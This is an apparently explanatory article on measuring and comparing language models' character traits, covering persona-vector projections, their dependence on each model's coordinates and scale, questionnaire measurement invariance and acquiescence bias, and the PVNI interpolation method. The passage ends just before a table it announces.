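# Comparing the Character of Different Language Models from Their Internal Activations

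## Trait directions, and why two models' scores share no scale

Large language models differ in character as well as in ability. Some flatter users more, invent facts more readily, or make more jokes than others. Researchers can measure such traits from a model's behavior, for instance by giving every model the same questionnaire and scoring the answers with the same key. They can also measure them from the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A trait score computed from those numbers is called an internal readout.

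Internal readouts can track one model through a conversation or a training run. Using them to compare two models is harder, because each model has its own internal coordinates and nothing in ordinary training makes the two sets agree.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer of the model computes an update and adds it to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define the residual stream at a given layer as the token's input embedding (its initial vector) plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. The values of this vector are the model's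 activations at that layer and token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, which it uses to choose what to write.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system of word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". A trait direction is a direction in one model's activation space along which activations shift when the model expresses a particular character trait.

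### Extracting a trait direction

The recipe comes from a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents in outline. Persona vector is their name for a trait direction. With the details that Lambert adds, the procedure runs like this:

1. The experimenter supplies a trait and a short description, for example sycophancy, described as excessive agreeableness and flattery. A strong language model turns these into pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it.
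2. The model under study answers questions under both prompts.
3. The experimenter sorts the responses into those that exhibit the trait and those that do not. An instruction to flatter does not always produce flattery, so another language model can rate each response. Such a judge score usually runs from 0 to 100.
4. For every response, the experimenter records the residual stream at one layer and averages it over the response tokens.
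5. Subtracting the mean of the suppressed group from the mean of the expressing group gives the direction:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Each layer yields its own v. In Lambert's account, the chosen v is the one with the strongest effect in steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model generates text.

To score a new activation a, one takes its projection, the length of a along v:

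score = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Here a · v is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by ‖v‖ makes the direction one unit long. The activation may come from the response or from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. According to Lambert, the projection at that last prompt token predicts how strongly the response will express the trait.

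Anthropic tested the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, and also for politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. Steering a model with a trait's vector produced the matching behavior. When system prompts ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, projections onto the trait's vector rose with how strongly the responses showed the trait. According to the authors' forum summary of *Persona vectors*, personality changes after finetuning (further training on a smaller dataset) correlated strongly with shifts along the vectors. Projections of the training data also predicted which datasets would cause such changes.

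Within one model, then, the direction measures the trait fairly well. Lambert also reports a study by Feng and colleagues of ten vectors for the poles of the Big Five personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, measured personality rose almost linearly with steering strength (R² above 0.94). But all of these results compare a model with itself under different prompts, training or steering. Anthropic suggests that readings could also help users know what kind of model they are talking to. That use would require scores that are meaningful outside the model that produced them.

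### Same outputs, different coordinates

The simplest obstacle to comparing two models' scores is that their vectors may differ in length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B with 4,096 residual dimensions and Qwen2.5 7B with 3,584, so no one can take the dot product of a direction from one with an activation from the other. Qwen3 8B also has 4,096 dimensions, so its dot product with a Llama vector can be computed, but it isn't a meaningful comparison because coordinate 17 in Llama, for example, has no connection with coordinate 17 in Qwen.

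One might hope that models which behave alike would at least score alike, each on its own direction. They need not, and the reason lies in how a transformer layer takes its input. In the common pre-norm design, each block first normalizes the residual stream and only then processes it. A widespread normalizer, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root of its mean squared coordinate. Write h for the residual stream and F for everything a block does after normalizing. Then

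h_next = h + F(norm(h))

Now build a second model whose residual stream is h′ = c·R·h, where c is a positive constant and R is a rotation. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, spell out the changes to the weights. RMSNorm removes c and keeps the rotation, so norm(h′) = R·norm(h). Each matrix that takes input from the stream absorbs the inverse rotation, and the block computes exactly what it computed before. Each matrix that writes to the stream gains a factor c·R, so the update arrives in the new coordinates:

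h′_next = c·R·h + c·R·F(norm(h)) = c·R·h_next

The same argument applies at every layer. The final normalizer then removes c and the output matrix undoes R, so the logits are unchanged and no behavioral test can distinguish the two models.

Engineers already make such copies. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, rotates the activations between blocks to remove extreme values. It relies on a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that an orthogonal change of coordinates (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) leaves the model's output unchanged. A trait direction extracted before such a rotation would point the wrong way after it, even though the model would behave the same.

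This holds only if the model normalizes before each block. RMSNorm layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and these gains must be folded into the next weight matrix before a general rotation is exact. LayerNorm, an older normalizer, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so Li and Shen first center the stream. The constant c must be the same at all layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that using a different constant at each depth preserves the function only in a network with an extra multiplier on the residual path, which the plain architecture lacks.

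*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains stay where they are, the only exact changes of coordinates are generally signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some. That still leaves an enormous number of equivalent models. When Sweeney applied random signed permutations to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logits changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which does not allow independent sign flips, and applying them changed its logits by about 106.

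Two separately trained models are not exact rotated copies of each other. But even if they behaved identically, their activations could differ in coordinates and overall size, so partial agreement in behavior cannot determine either one.

### A worked example

Suppose model A has only two residual dimensions, and its sycophancy direction is (1, 0). If its activation at some token is (3, 4), the projection of that activation onto the direction is 3.

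Model B's activations are model A's rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise and scaled by 10. The rotation takes the activation (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and scaling makes it (−40, 30). The trait direction rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Extracting the direction from B's own activations would give the same result, because the difference between the two group means rotates and scales with the activations, and normalizing it to length one removes the scaling. The activation's projection onto the trait direction in B is 30.

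| | Activation | Own direction | Score on own direction | Score on A's direction | Cosine with own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Model B | (−40, 30) | (0, 1) | 30 | −40 | 0.6 |

RMSNorm turns A's activation into roughly (0.85, 1.13) and B's into (−1.13, 0.85), which is A's vector rotated by a quarter turn. B's next weight matrix undoes the rotation, so the two models will write the same text. But B scores ten times as high on its own direction as A does on A's, and B scores −40 on A's direction, which looks like a strong aversion to flattery. A quarter turn in the plane swaps the coordinates and flips one sign, so it is one of Sweeney's signed permutations and can be undone even with the gains in place.

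Omitting the division by ‖v‖ widens the gap between the two models' scores. If the group means in A differ by (1, 0), those in B differ by (0, 10), and the plain dot products are 3 and 300, because the factor of 10 scales both the activation and the direction.

### Axis, unit and zero

We can compare the levels of two readouts only if they share an axis (what they measure), a unit (how large one step is), and a zero (where the scale starts). Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers share an axis but have different units and zeros. A thermometer and a barometer have different axes because one measures temperature and the other measures pressure.

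In the simplest case a model's score depends linearly on its true trait level t:

score = k·t + m

The constant k sets the unit of the score, and m sets its zero. Equal scores from two models imply equal trait levels only if k and m are the same in both models and t stands for the same trait. In the worked example, k is ten times larger in B than in A. Applying A's direction to B has a more basic problem, because it measures the wrong axis. The −40 comes from B's second coordinate before the turn, and that coordinate had nothing to do with sycophancy.

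Real traits may not be linear. The *Persona vectors* summary leaves open whether linear methods capture some personality traits less well than others. A trait could also be close to linear in one model but not in another, in which case no choice of k and m would make the two models' scores comparable.

The unit differs greatly between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models represent arithmetic, measured the mean length of the residual stream at five layers of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. At each layer it was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker report an even wider gap in variance, about 0.01 per dimension in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. The unit also changes with depth within a model. Across the five layers in the arithmetic study, the mean length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama.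 Choosing the layer with the strongest steering effect is sensible within one model, but it can therefore also change the unit of the score.

### What cosine similarity repairs

An obvious remedy is to divide by the length of the activation too. That gives the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction:

cosine = (a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

In the example, the cosine is 3/5 for model A and 30/50 for model B, so both get 0.6. Rotation doesn't change angles and a constant multiplier cancels, so the cosines with each model's own direction always agree when one model's activations are an exact rotated and scaled copy of the other's.

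Cosine divides the projection by ‖a‖, which depends on the whole activation, and most of that may be unrelated to the trait. In a three-dimensional version of the example, model A has activation (3, 4, 0) and a model C has (3, 4, 100). C's third coordinate is 100 on every response, flattering or not, so it cancels in the difference of means and C's sycophancy direction is still (1, 0, 0). The projection is 3 in both models, but the cosine is 0.6 in A and about 0.03 in C. Comparing the models by cosine would make A seem twenty times as sycophantic as C because of a coordinate that doesn't vary with sycophancy.

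Coordinates of this kind are common in real models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity in every transformer it tested. In two layers of XLNet, an early language model, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the expected cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the top dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. The pattern persists in newer models, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found activation spikes orders of magnitude above the baseline variance in all 12 of the Llama and Qwen models it tested.

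The size of the spikes depends heavily on the model. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 checkpoints (saved states of a model) from 8 families and recorded the largest activation in each. The maximum was about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it but only in the hundreds in Qwen3.5-27B, which has the same nominal size. Even within one family, it was 35,328 in Qwen3-32B and 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The residual stream carried the largest value in 22 of the 24 checkpoints in the main analysis. Repeated runs on samples of 1,000 texts gave the same orders of magnitude, so the results don't depend on a few unusual texts.

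*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found massive activations in every token's representation in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and they grew with model size. Such activations can affect an average over response tokens, whereas a spike on only the first token of a text would do little to it. Within those families, a larger model can therefore get a lower cosine from its size alone.

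Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation shrinks the spikes, but it also makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates. Two models that differ only by a general rotation, and so behave identically, would again receive different scores.

### Why zero is not neutral

It is tempting to read a positive projection as "has the trait" and a negative one as "has its opposite". That reading assumes that activations spread evenly around the origin, and they do not. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe them as offset in a consistent direction and write each activation as a sum:

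x = α·f + b + noise

where f represents the behavior, α its strength, and b is an offset common to all of the model's activations. Project this onto f and the score becomes α‖f‖ plus the length of b along f, plus noise. With no trace of the behavior (α = 0) the score is whatever b contributes. Subtracting group means removes b from the direction, as with the third coordinate of model C, but b is still there in each activation one scores.

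Suppose model A's average activation on ordinary text is (5, 1), which gives an average score of 5. Its score of 3 is then positive but two units below its average. If the average activation were (1, 1), the same score would be two units above average.

Jorgensen and colleagues show that the offset can hide the differences between genres. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over stories of one genre and looked up the words closest to each average. The top five words were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful" for fantasy, science fiction and sports alike. After they subtracted the mean activation over general training text, the closest words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "mystical", and those for sports included "victorious" and "cheering".

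Subtracting a mean cancels the constant term. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, where centering the input removes the term. But the new zero is the average over the texts used to compute the mean. If those texts are customer-service transcripts, a politeness score of zero means as polite as the average transcript. Centering two models on the same texts gives them a common reference in that sense, but zero still isn't neutral, because one model may respond to those texts more sycophantically than the other, and centering removes that difference.

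### Different directions, same behavior

The trait direction within a model may not be unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many directions can steer a model in the same way. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by approximately J·v, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the activation. If J sends some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Such a v₀ exists whenever J has lower rank than the number of residual dimensions, which is plausible in large models. The proof covers only this linear approximation.

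Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits and 50 contrasting prompt pairs per trait. They steered once with v and once with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, and had text classifiers score the outputs. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction of greatest variance. These directions were far apart, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, but the classifier scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

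This evidence for the strong form of the claim is weaker than it looks. The vector added in the classifier test had length one, which is a small change if v is much longer. Two steered outputs will also score alike if neither vector changed the classifier's score much. In one set of tests on different kinds of prompts, truthfulness and agreeableness showed differences of around 0.7, which the authors attribute to noisy classifiers. When they looked at the logits, the added vector, now as long as v, clearly had an effect. For formality in Llama, steering moved the logits by 119 and the extra vector moved them by a further 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the figures were 113 and 118. So the random vectors did not lie in the null space that the proof describes. The experiments do support the weaker claim that trait classifiers cannot tell many quite different directions apart.

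Two directions can steer a model identically and still rank its responses differently. Suppose that the later layers of model A ignore the second coordinate, so that (1, 0) and (1, 1) steer it identically. Two responses have activations (3, 4) and (4, 1). On the direction (1, 0) they score 3 and 4, but on (1, 1), scaled to length one, they score about 4.9 and 3.5, which reverses their order. Successful steering in each of two models therefore doesn't prove that their directions share an axis. Using the same prompts, judge and difference of means in both models removes disagreement caused by different methods, but whether the method picks out the same trait in each model still has to be tested.

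## What questionnaires hold constant across models

Psychologists who compare people from two countries often give both groups the same questionnaire, then check whether it measures the same trait in each. Researchers now give such questionnaires to language models, and the same check applies. The check is easier for questionnaires than for trait directions, because every model answers the same items.

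### Giving a personality test to a model

A personality inventory is a list of short statements called items. The respondent rates each one, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many inventories measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

To test a model, the researcher puts an item and its response options into a prompt and records the number the model returns. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested models from 17 developers this way, starting a new conversation for each item so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Because models choose their words partly at random, Contreras asked every item 30 times and averaged the answers. Seven of the models also output the probability of each possible answer, and averages calculated from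 those probabilities agreed almost perfectly with the 30-run means (r = 0.999).

The scoring key then turns the answers into a trait score. Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score. For example, a model that agrees with "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question" gets a lower verbosity score. On a five-point scale, the scorer replaces a reverse-keyed answer x with 6 − x and then averages all the items for that trait.

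A questionnaire gives two models the same items, response scale and scoring key, even if their residual streams differ in size. A verbosity score of 4.2 comes from the same calculation for both. But two equally verbose models might not give the same answers.

### The measurement model

Psychologists usually describe the link between a trait and an answer with a straight line:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

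The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and the error covers everything else. This is the line score = k·t + m from the previous section, with the loading as k and the intercept as m, except that a questionnaire has one such line for each item.

A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, use the psychologist William Meredith's definition from 1993:

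F(X | t, g) = F(X | t)

Here X stands for the answers, t for the trait level, g for the group and F for the distribution. The groups are usually populations of people, but they could also be two language models. Researchers test the property in levels, each of which adds a condition:

1. Same structure (configural invariance). The same items measure the same traits in every group. If this fails, the groups' scale scores are not comparable at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire. This level corresponds to the axis.
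2. Equal loadings (metric invariance). A one-unit increase in the trait then has the same meaning in every group, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* puts it. This level corresponds to the unit.
3. Equal intercepts as well (scalar invariance). People with the same trait level then have the same item scores regardless of group, as *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* explains. This level corresponds to the zero.

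The levels correspond only roughly to axis, unit and zero, because loadings also affect the axis. If party-going dominates an extraversion score in one model and talkativeness dominates it in another, the two scores measure somewhat different things. The levels still show which comparisons are safe. Equal loadings are enough to determine whether a new system prompt raised extraversion more in model A than in model B, but determining which model is more extraverted also requires equal intercepts.

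### Two models with the same trait level

Suppose models A and B have the same level of extraversion, t = 2. The item "I start conversations" has a loading of 0.5 in both, but the intercept is 2 in A and 3 in B. Without error, their answers are:

A: 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

B: 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4

At this loading, a one-point difference on the item corresponds to a two-unit difference in the trait, so anyone who assumed equal intercepts would conclude that B is two units more extraverted than A.

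More items of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. If B answers one point too high on all of them, its answers look exactly like those of a model with t = 4. In general, adding loading × d to every intercept has the same effect as adding d to the trait:

intercept + loading × d + loading × t = intercept + loading × (t + d)

A statistical test of invariance can't detect a shift of this form, however many answers it uses, unless the questionnaire includes items that the shift and the trait affect in opposite directions. For example, if B's extra point comes from a habit of agreeing, an added reverse-keyed item, "I keep quiet", could have a loading of −0.5 and intercepts of 4 in A and 5 in B.

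| | "I start conversations" | "I keep quiet", raw | "I keep quiet", after 6 − x | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A model's habit of agreeing raises its scores on forward items and lowers them on reverse items. Equal numbers of each cancel the effect, as long as the habit is equally strong on both. They don't remove a preference for socially desirable answers, which raises agreement with "I stay calm" and lowers agreement with "I lose my temper", just as being calmer would.

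### Loadings outside the population a test was made for

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five inventory 100 times and showed that invariance fails. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should measure open-mindedness, but its standardized loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and only 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

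The comparison has a weakness here because it treats 100 runs of one model like 100 different people. If GPT-4's open-mindedness hardly varies from run to run, even an item that measures it perfectly will have a low loading. Sühr and colleagues also had to drop 18 items on which GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. Their results show that the human calibration does not carry over to repeated runs of GPT-4, but they did not compare GPT-4 with another model. They argue that invariance between models can't be assumed, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data.

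*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that loadings differed in the opposite direction. A digital twin here is a language model that answers in place of a particular person, given some information about them. When Gemma-4-31B-it received demographic information, 51 of 60 Big Five items passed the structural stage. Of those, 15 showed evidence of unequal loadings between twins and people, and 14 of the 15 had higher loadings in the twins. When the model received memories of the COVID period instead, the number of such items fell to 10. So the unit can change with the prompt's content, even when the model and the items stay the same.

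### A habit of agreeing

Much stronger evidence about intercepts comes from a comparison of many models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Their response model includes a bias b for each respondent, a tendency to answer high or low regardless of content. On a five-point scale, the average raw answers are then:

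forward items: t + b

reverse items: 6 − t + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait t. The correlation is therefore negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive if they differ more in bias.

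Across the Big Five, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. Five models gave every item the same number, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

Larger models had slightly less bias, though the trend was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones, but their correlations were still positive.

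Some of this could arise because chat models really do differ little in human traits. Even then, the differences between their scores would still be mostly bias. The estimate may also overstate trait variation, because a preference for desirable answers depends on the content of the items and is therefore counted as part of the trait.

The extended analysis covered 29 scales and tasks, including choices between lotteries. How consistent the models' answers appeared depended almost entirely on the proportion of items for which trait and bias favored opposite answers. When there were few such items, bias alone could make the answers look consistent. Choosing different items also changed the profile a model appeared to have.

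### Many questionnaires, one dimension

Balanced keying can't fix a scale that measures something other than its name suggests. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to emotion regulation and well-being. A single component (a weighted combination of the questionnaire scores) explained 47.1% of the variation between models, and the next explained 12.0%. An empathy questionnaire and one on difficulties with emotions both correlated above 0.9 in absolute value with the first component, so the two ranked the models in much the same order, or in reverse.

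The paper interprets the component as partly reflecting how readily a model claims to have experiences. In a second condition, the models were told to answer as a typical human, so they didn't need to claim anything about themselves. Each model's score on the items where this instruction reduced disagreement between models correlated at 0.86 with the component. Items that human raters judged to be about inner life tended to go with high scores on the component, while those judged socially desirable tended to go with low scores.

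This explanation is incomplete, since the six properties that the raters judged accounted for only 22.1% of the differences between items. Plisiecki and colleagues also weighted the answers by their observed pattern instead of using the published keys, so the result does not directly describe conventional trait scores. But it does suggest that a gap between two models on an empathy scale may largely reflect how willing each model is to say "I feel".

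### A questionnaire made for language models

Human traits may be the wrong ones to ask about. Contreras tested this by writing new items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He wrote 300 items, with 20 statements and 5 multiple-choice scenarios for each of 12 candidate dimensions, and reverse-keyed about half of the statements. He used these dimensions only to guide the writing, and derived the final traits from the models' answers.

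For that step, Contreras ran a factor analysis, which groups statements whose scores rise and fall together, on 15 of the 30 runs. He kept the 100 of 240 statements that had a loading of at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on all others. They formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The other 15 runs gave nearly the same factors, with a similarity of at least 0.957 out of 1. The statements within each factor were also highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 out of 1. However, the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models, and its similarity fell to 0.611 without them.

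Contreras then compared the self-reports with behavior. Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, giving 2,500 responses in total. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on the five traits, and three language models served as judges and rated all 2,500. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
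| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behave, but the self-reports barely matched the human ratings. Noise in those ratings does not explain the mismatch, because Contreras estimates that correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible despite it. The failure is clearest for guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even self-reported verbosity, which did best of the five traits, had almost no relation to the number of words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

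With only 25 models, the correlations for single traits are uncertain. The interval for verbosity, for example, runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The interval for the mean correlation is much narrower, from −0.07 to 0.18, so a strong overall match is unlikely. The ranking of the models also depends on question format, with statements and scenarios about the same dimensions producing unrelated orders (r = −0.07).

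A shared unit or zero would not change these correlations, because correlation does not depend on either. Intercepts that differ between models would lower them, and so would a questionnaire that measures self-presentation instead of behavior. Contreras favors the second explanation. He also found that self-reported responsiveness tracked the judges' scores much more closely than people's ratings. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), but it is a reason to be cautious about judge scores, which researchers also use to extract trait directions.

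### Recognizable models

Unlike internal readouts, questionnaires don't require access to a model's weights, so researchers can test closed models, and anyone can repeat the test on a new version. Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested nine models entirely through their providers' interfaces. They gave each model seven questionnaires, 157 items in all, five times in Chinese and five times in English.

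Sha and colleagues trained classifiers to identify models from their answers, using four of the five repeats for training and the remaining one for testing. The classifiers were correct 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Adding information about which items a model had left unanswered raised this to about 84%. Classifiers trained only on English answers identified the model for up to 78% of the Chinese answers, and those trained only on Chinese answers reached 73% on the English ones. The differences between models are therefore repeatable, and many of them persist across languages.

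An earlier study, *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that models' scores varied more than people's on a retest and changed when the items were reworded. A model's scores could fluctuate more than a person's and still differ enough from other models' scores to identify it, so this need not contradict the later finding. Sha and colleagues also saw some models' scores change when they reworded the instructions, but they ran the second version two months after the first, so updates to the models may have contributed.

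In their data, the set of items answered can also differ between models. Models could reply that a statement did not apply to them, and after up to five attempts 13% of items still had no valid answer. The rate was 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Sha and colleagues average only the items a model answered, so two models' extraversion scores can come from different sets of statements.

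Language also makes a scale's zero point ambiguous. Scores for loyalty and respect for authority tended to be higher in Chinese than in English, and scores for fairness and agreeableness tended to be lower. The models may behave differently in the two languages, or the translated items may have different intercepts. The scores alone are not enough to tell which, and the paper warns against assuming that translations are equivalent measures.

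A questionnaire can have a high identification rate without measuring the trait it is meant to measure. If a model answers 4 to every item, its answers are perfectly repeatable and a classifier could identify it in any language, but the answers contain no information about extraversion. Internal readouts can have the same problem. In the earlier two-dimensional example, repeated measurements would always give 3 for one model and 30 for the other, even though both write exactly the same text.

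## Scoring a model between its own prompted extremes

A projection of 3 in one model is hard to compare with a projection of 30 in another without knowing where each model's scale starts and ends. An experimenter can set these endpoints by prompting each model to suppress the trait and then to express it, and can then find where the model's ordinary behavior lies between them. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) uses this idea in a scoring method called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI).

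### From three prompts to one score

PVNI scores one model on one trait at a time:

1. The model answers a set of open questions under three instructions: one promotes the trait, one suppresses it and one is neutral. For extraversion, one question asks how the model would spend a free evening.
2. A judge model rates the promoted and suppressed answers from 0 to 100. Their averages are s_pos and s_neg. The judge does not rate the neutral answers.
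3. The experimenter averages the activations for each instruction, as in the extraction recipe, to get h_pos, h_neg and h_neu.
4. Subtraction gives the trait direction, v_p = h_pos − h_neg, and the neutral state's offset from the suppressed extreme, v_n = h_neu − h_neg.
5. Projecting v_n onto v_p gives a coefficient. The experimenter clips it, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
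6. The coefficient then interpolates between the two judge scores.

Steps 5 and 6 use these formulas:

coef = (v_n · v_p) / (v_p · v_p)

score = s_neg + coef × (s_pos − s_neg)

The coefficient measures position along the direction v_p. Subtracting h_neg makes it 0 at the suppressed extreme, and dividing by v_p · v_p makes it 1 at the other extreme. Step 6 converts the coefficient to rating points on the judge's scale, with zero at a rating of 0.

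The coefficient solves the coordinate problem from the first section. Suppose model A's average activation is (1, 4) when it suppresses the trait, (5, 4) when it expresses it and (3, 4) under the neutral prompt. Then v_p is (4, 0), v_n is (2, 0) and the coefficient is 8/16 = 0.5. A copy of A with its activations turned 90 degrees and multiplied by 10 has averages, in the same order, of (−40, 10), (−40, 50) and (−40, 30). Now v_p is (0, 40), v_n is (0, 20) and the coefficient is 800/1600, which is also 0.5. The constant third coordinate that distorted model C's cosine would cancel in both subtractions.

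### Two rankings from the same measurements

Now let A and B be two models that behave differently. The judge and the activations give these values:

| | s_neg | s_pos | Coefficient | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 95 | 0.50 | 5 + 0.50 × 90 = 50 |
| Model B | 30 | 80 | 0.45 | 30 + 0.45 × 50 = 52.5 |

A has the higher coefficient, but B has the higher final score. The coefficient measures where a model's neutral state falls within its own range. A's is halfway between its extremes, and B's is slightly closer to the suppressed end. The final score estimates the score the judge would have given the neutral answers. B's can be higher because its range starts at 30, so even its suppressed answers show a fair amount of the trait.

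The final score shows which model is more extraverted in ordinary use, while the coefficient measures how much of a model's promptable range it uses by default.

### Spread across rewordings

Ma and colleagues tested three models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, on the Big Five. GPT-5.2 wrote the prompts and questions, and GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. Scoring all five traits took about two GPU-hours per model. For closed models, Ma and colleagues suggest approximating the method from output probabilities or training an open model to imitate the closed one.

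To see how much scores change with the wording of the prompts, they ran ten prompt sets with different questions about the same trait and ten with reworded instructions. For comparison, they gave the models two personality questionnaires and had the judge rate open answers directly.

When the questions changed, Qwen's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 2.49 points with PVNI and 15.31 with judged open answers. The two questionnaires gave 10.50 and 12.76, although their items were only reworded, a milder change than new questions. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every trait in every model, though the margin was sometimes tiny. For Qwen's agreeableness, the standard deviations were 0.68 with PVNI and 0.69 with judged answers. Mistral's extraversion score still had a standard deviation of 5.89 points with PVNI, compared with 24.86 with judged answers.

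The trait directions were also fairly stable. Extraversion directions from different prompt wordings had an average cosine of 0.79 with each other, compared with 0.58 between extraversion and assertiveness. Agreeableness was more stable, with a cosine of 0.92 across wordings and 0.45 with politeness.

Another test set the extremes with Chinese prompts instead of English ones. The judge's rating of Qwen's answers rose from 15.0 to 20.5 when extraversion was suppressed and fell from 75.5 to 74.0 when it was promoted. The final score moved only from 42.90 to 42.54, so the coefficient must have dropped from about 0.46 to 0.41, as it should if the lower extreme moves toward an unchanged neutral state. If the coefficient had stayed at 0.46, the score would have been about 45. That difference is within the normal spread across prompts, so the evidence is modest, but none of the five traits' final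 scores changed by more than 0.4 points. The final score therefore seems to adjust for shifts in the extremes within one model.

### Why a stable score can be wrong

A score can be stable without measuring the trait, as when a model picks 4 for every questionnaire item. PVNI scores have a milder form of this problem because they cannot leave the range between the two judged extremes. The published English extremes for Qwen show how much this matters. In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

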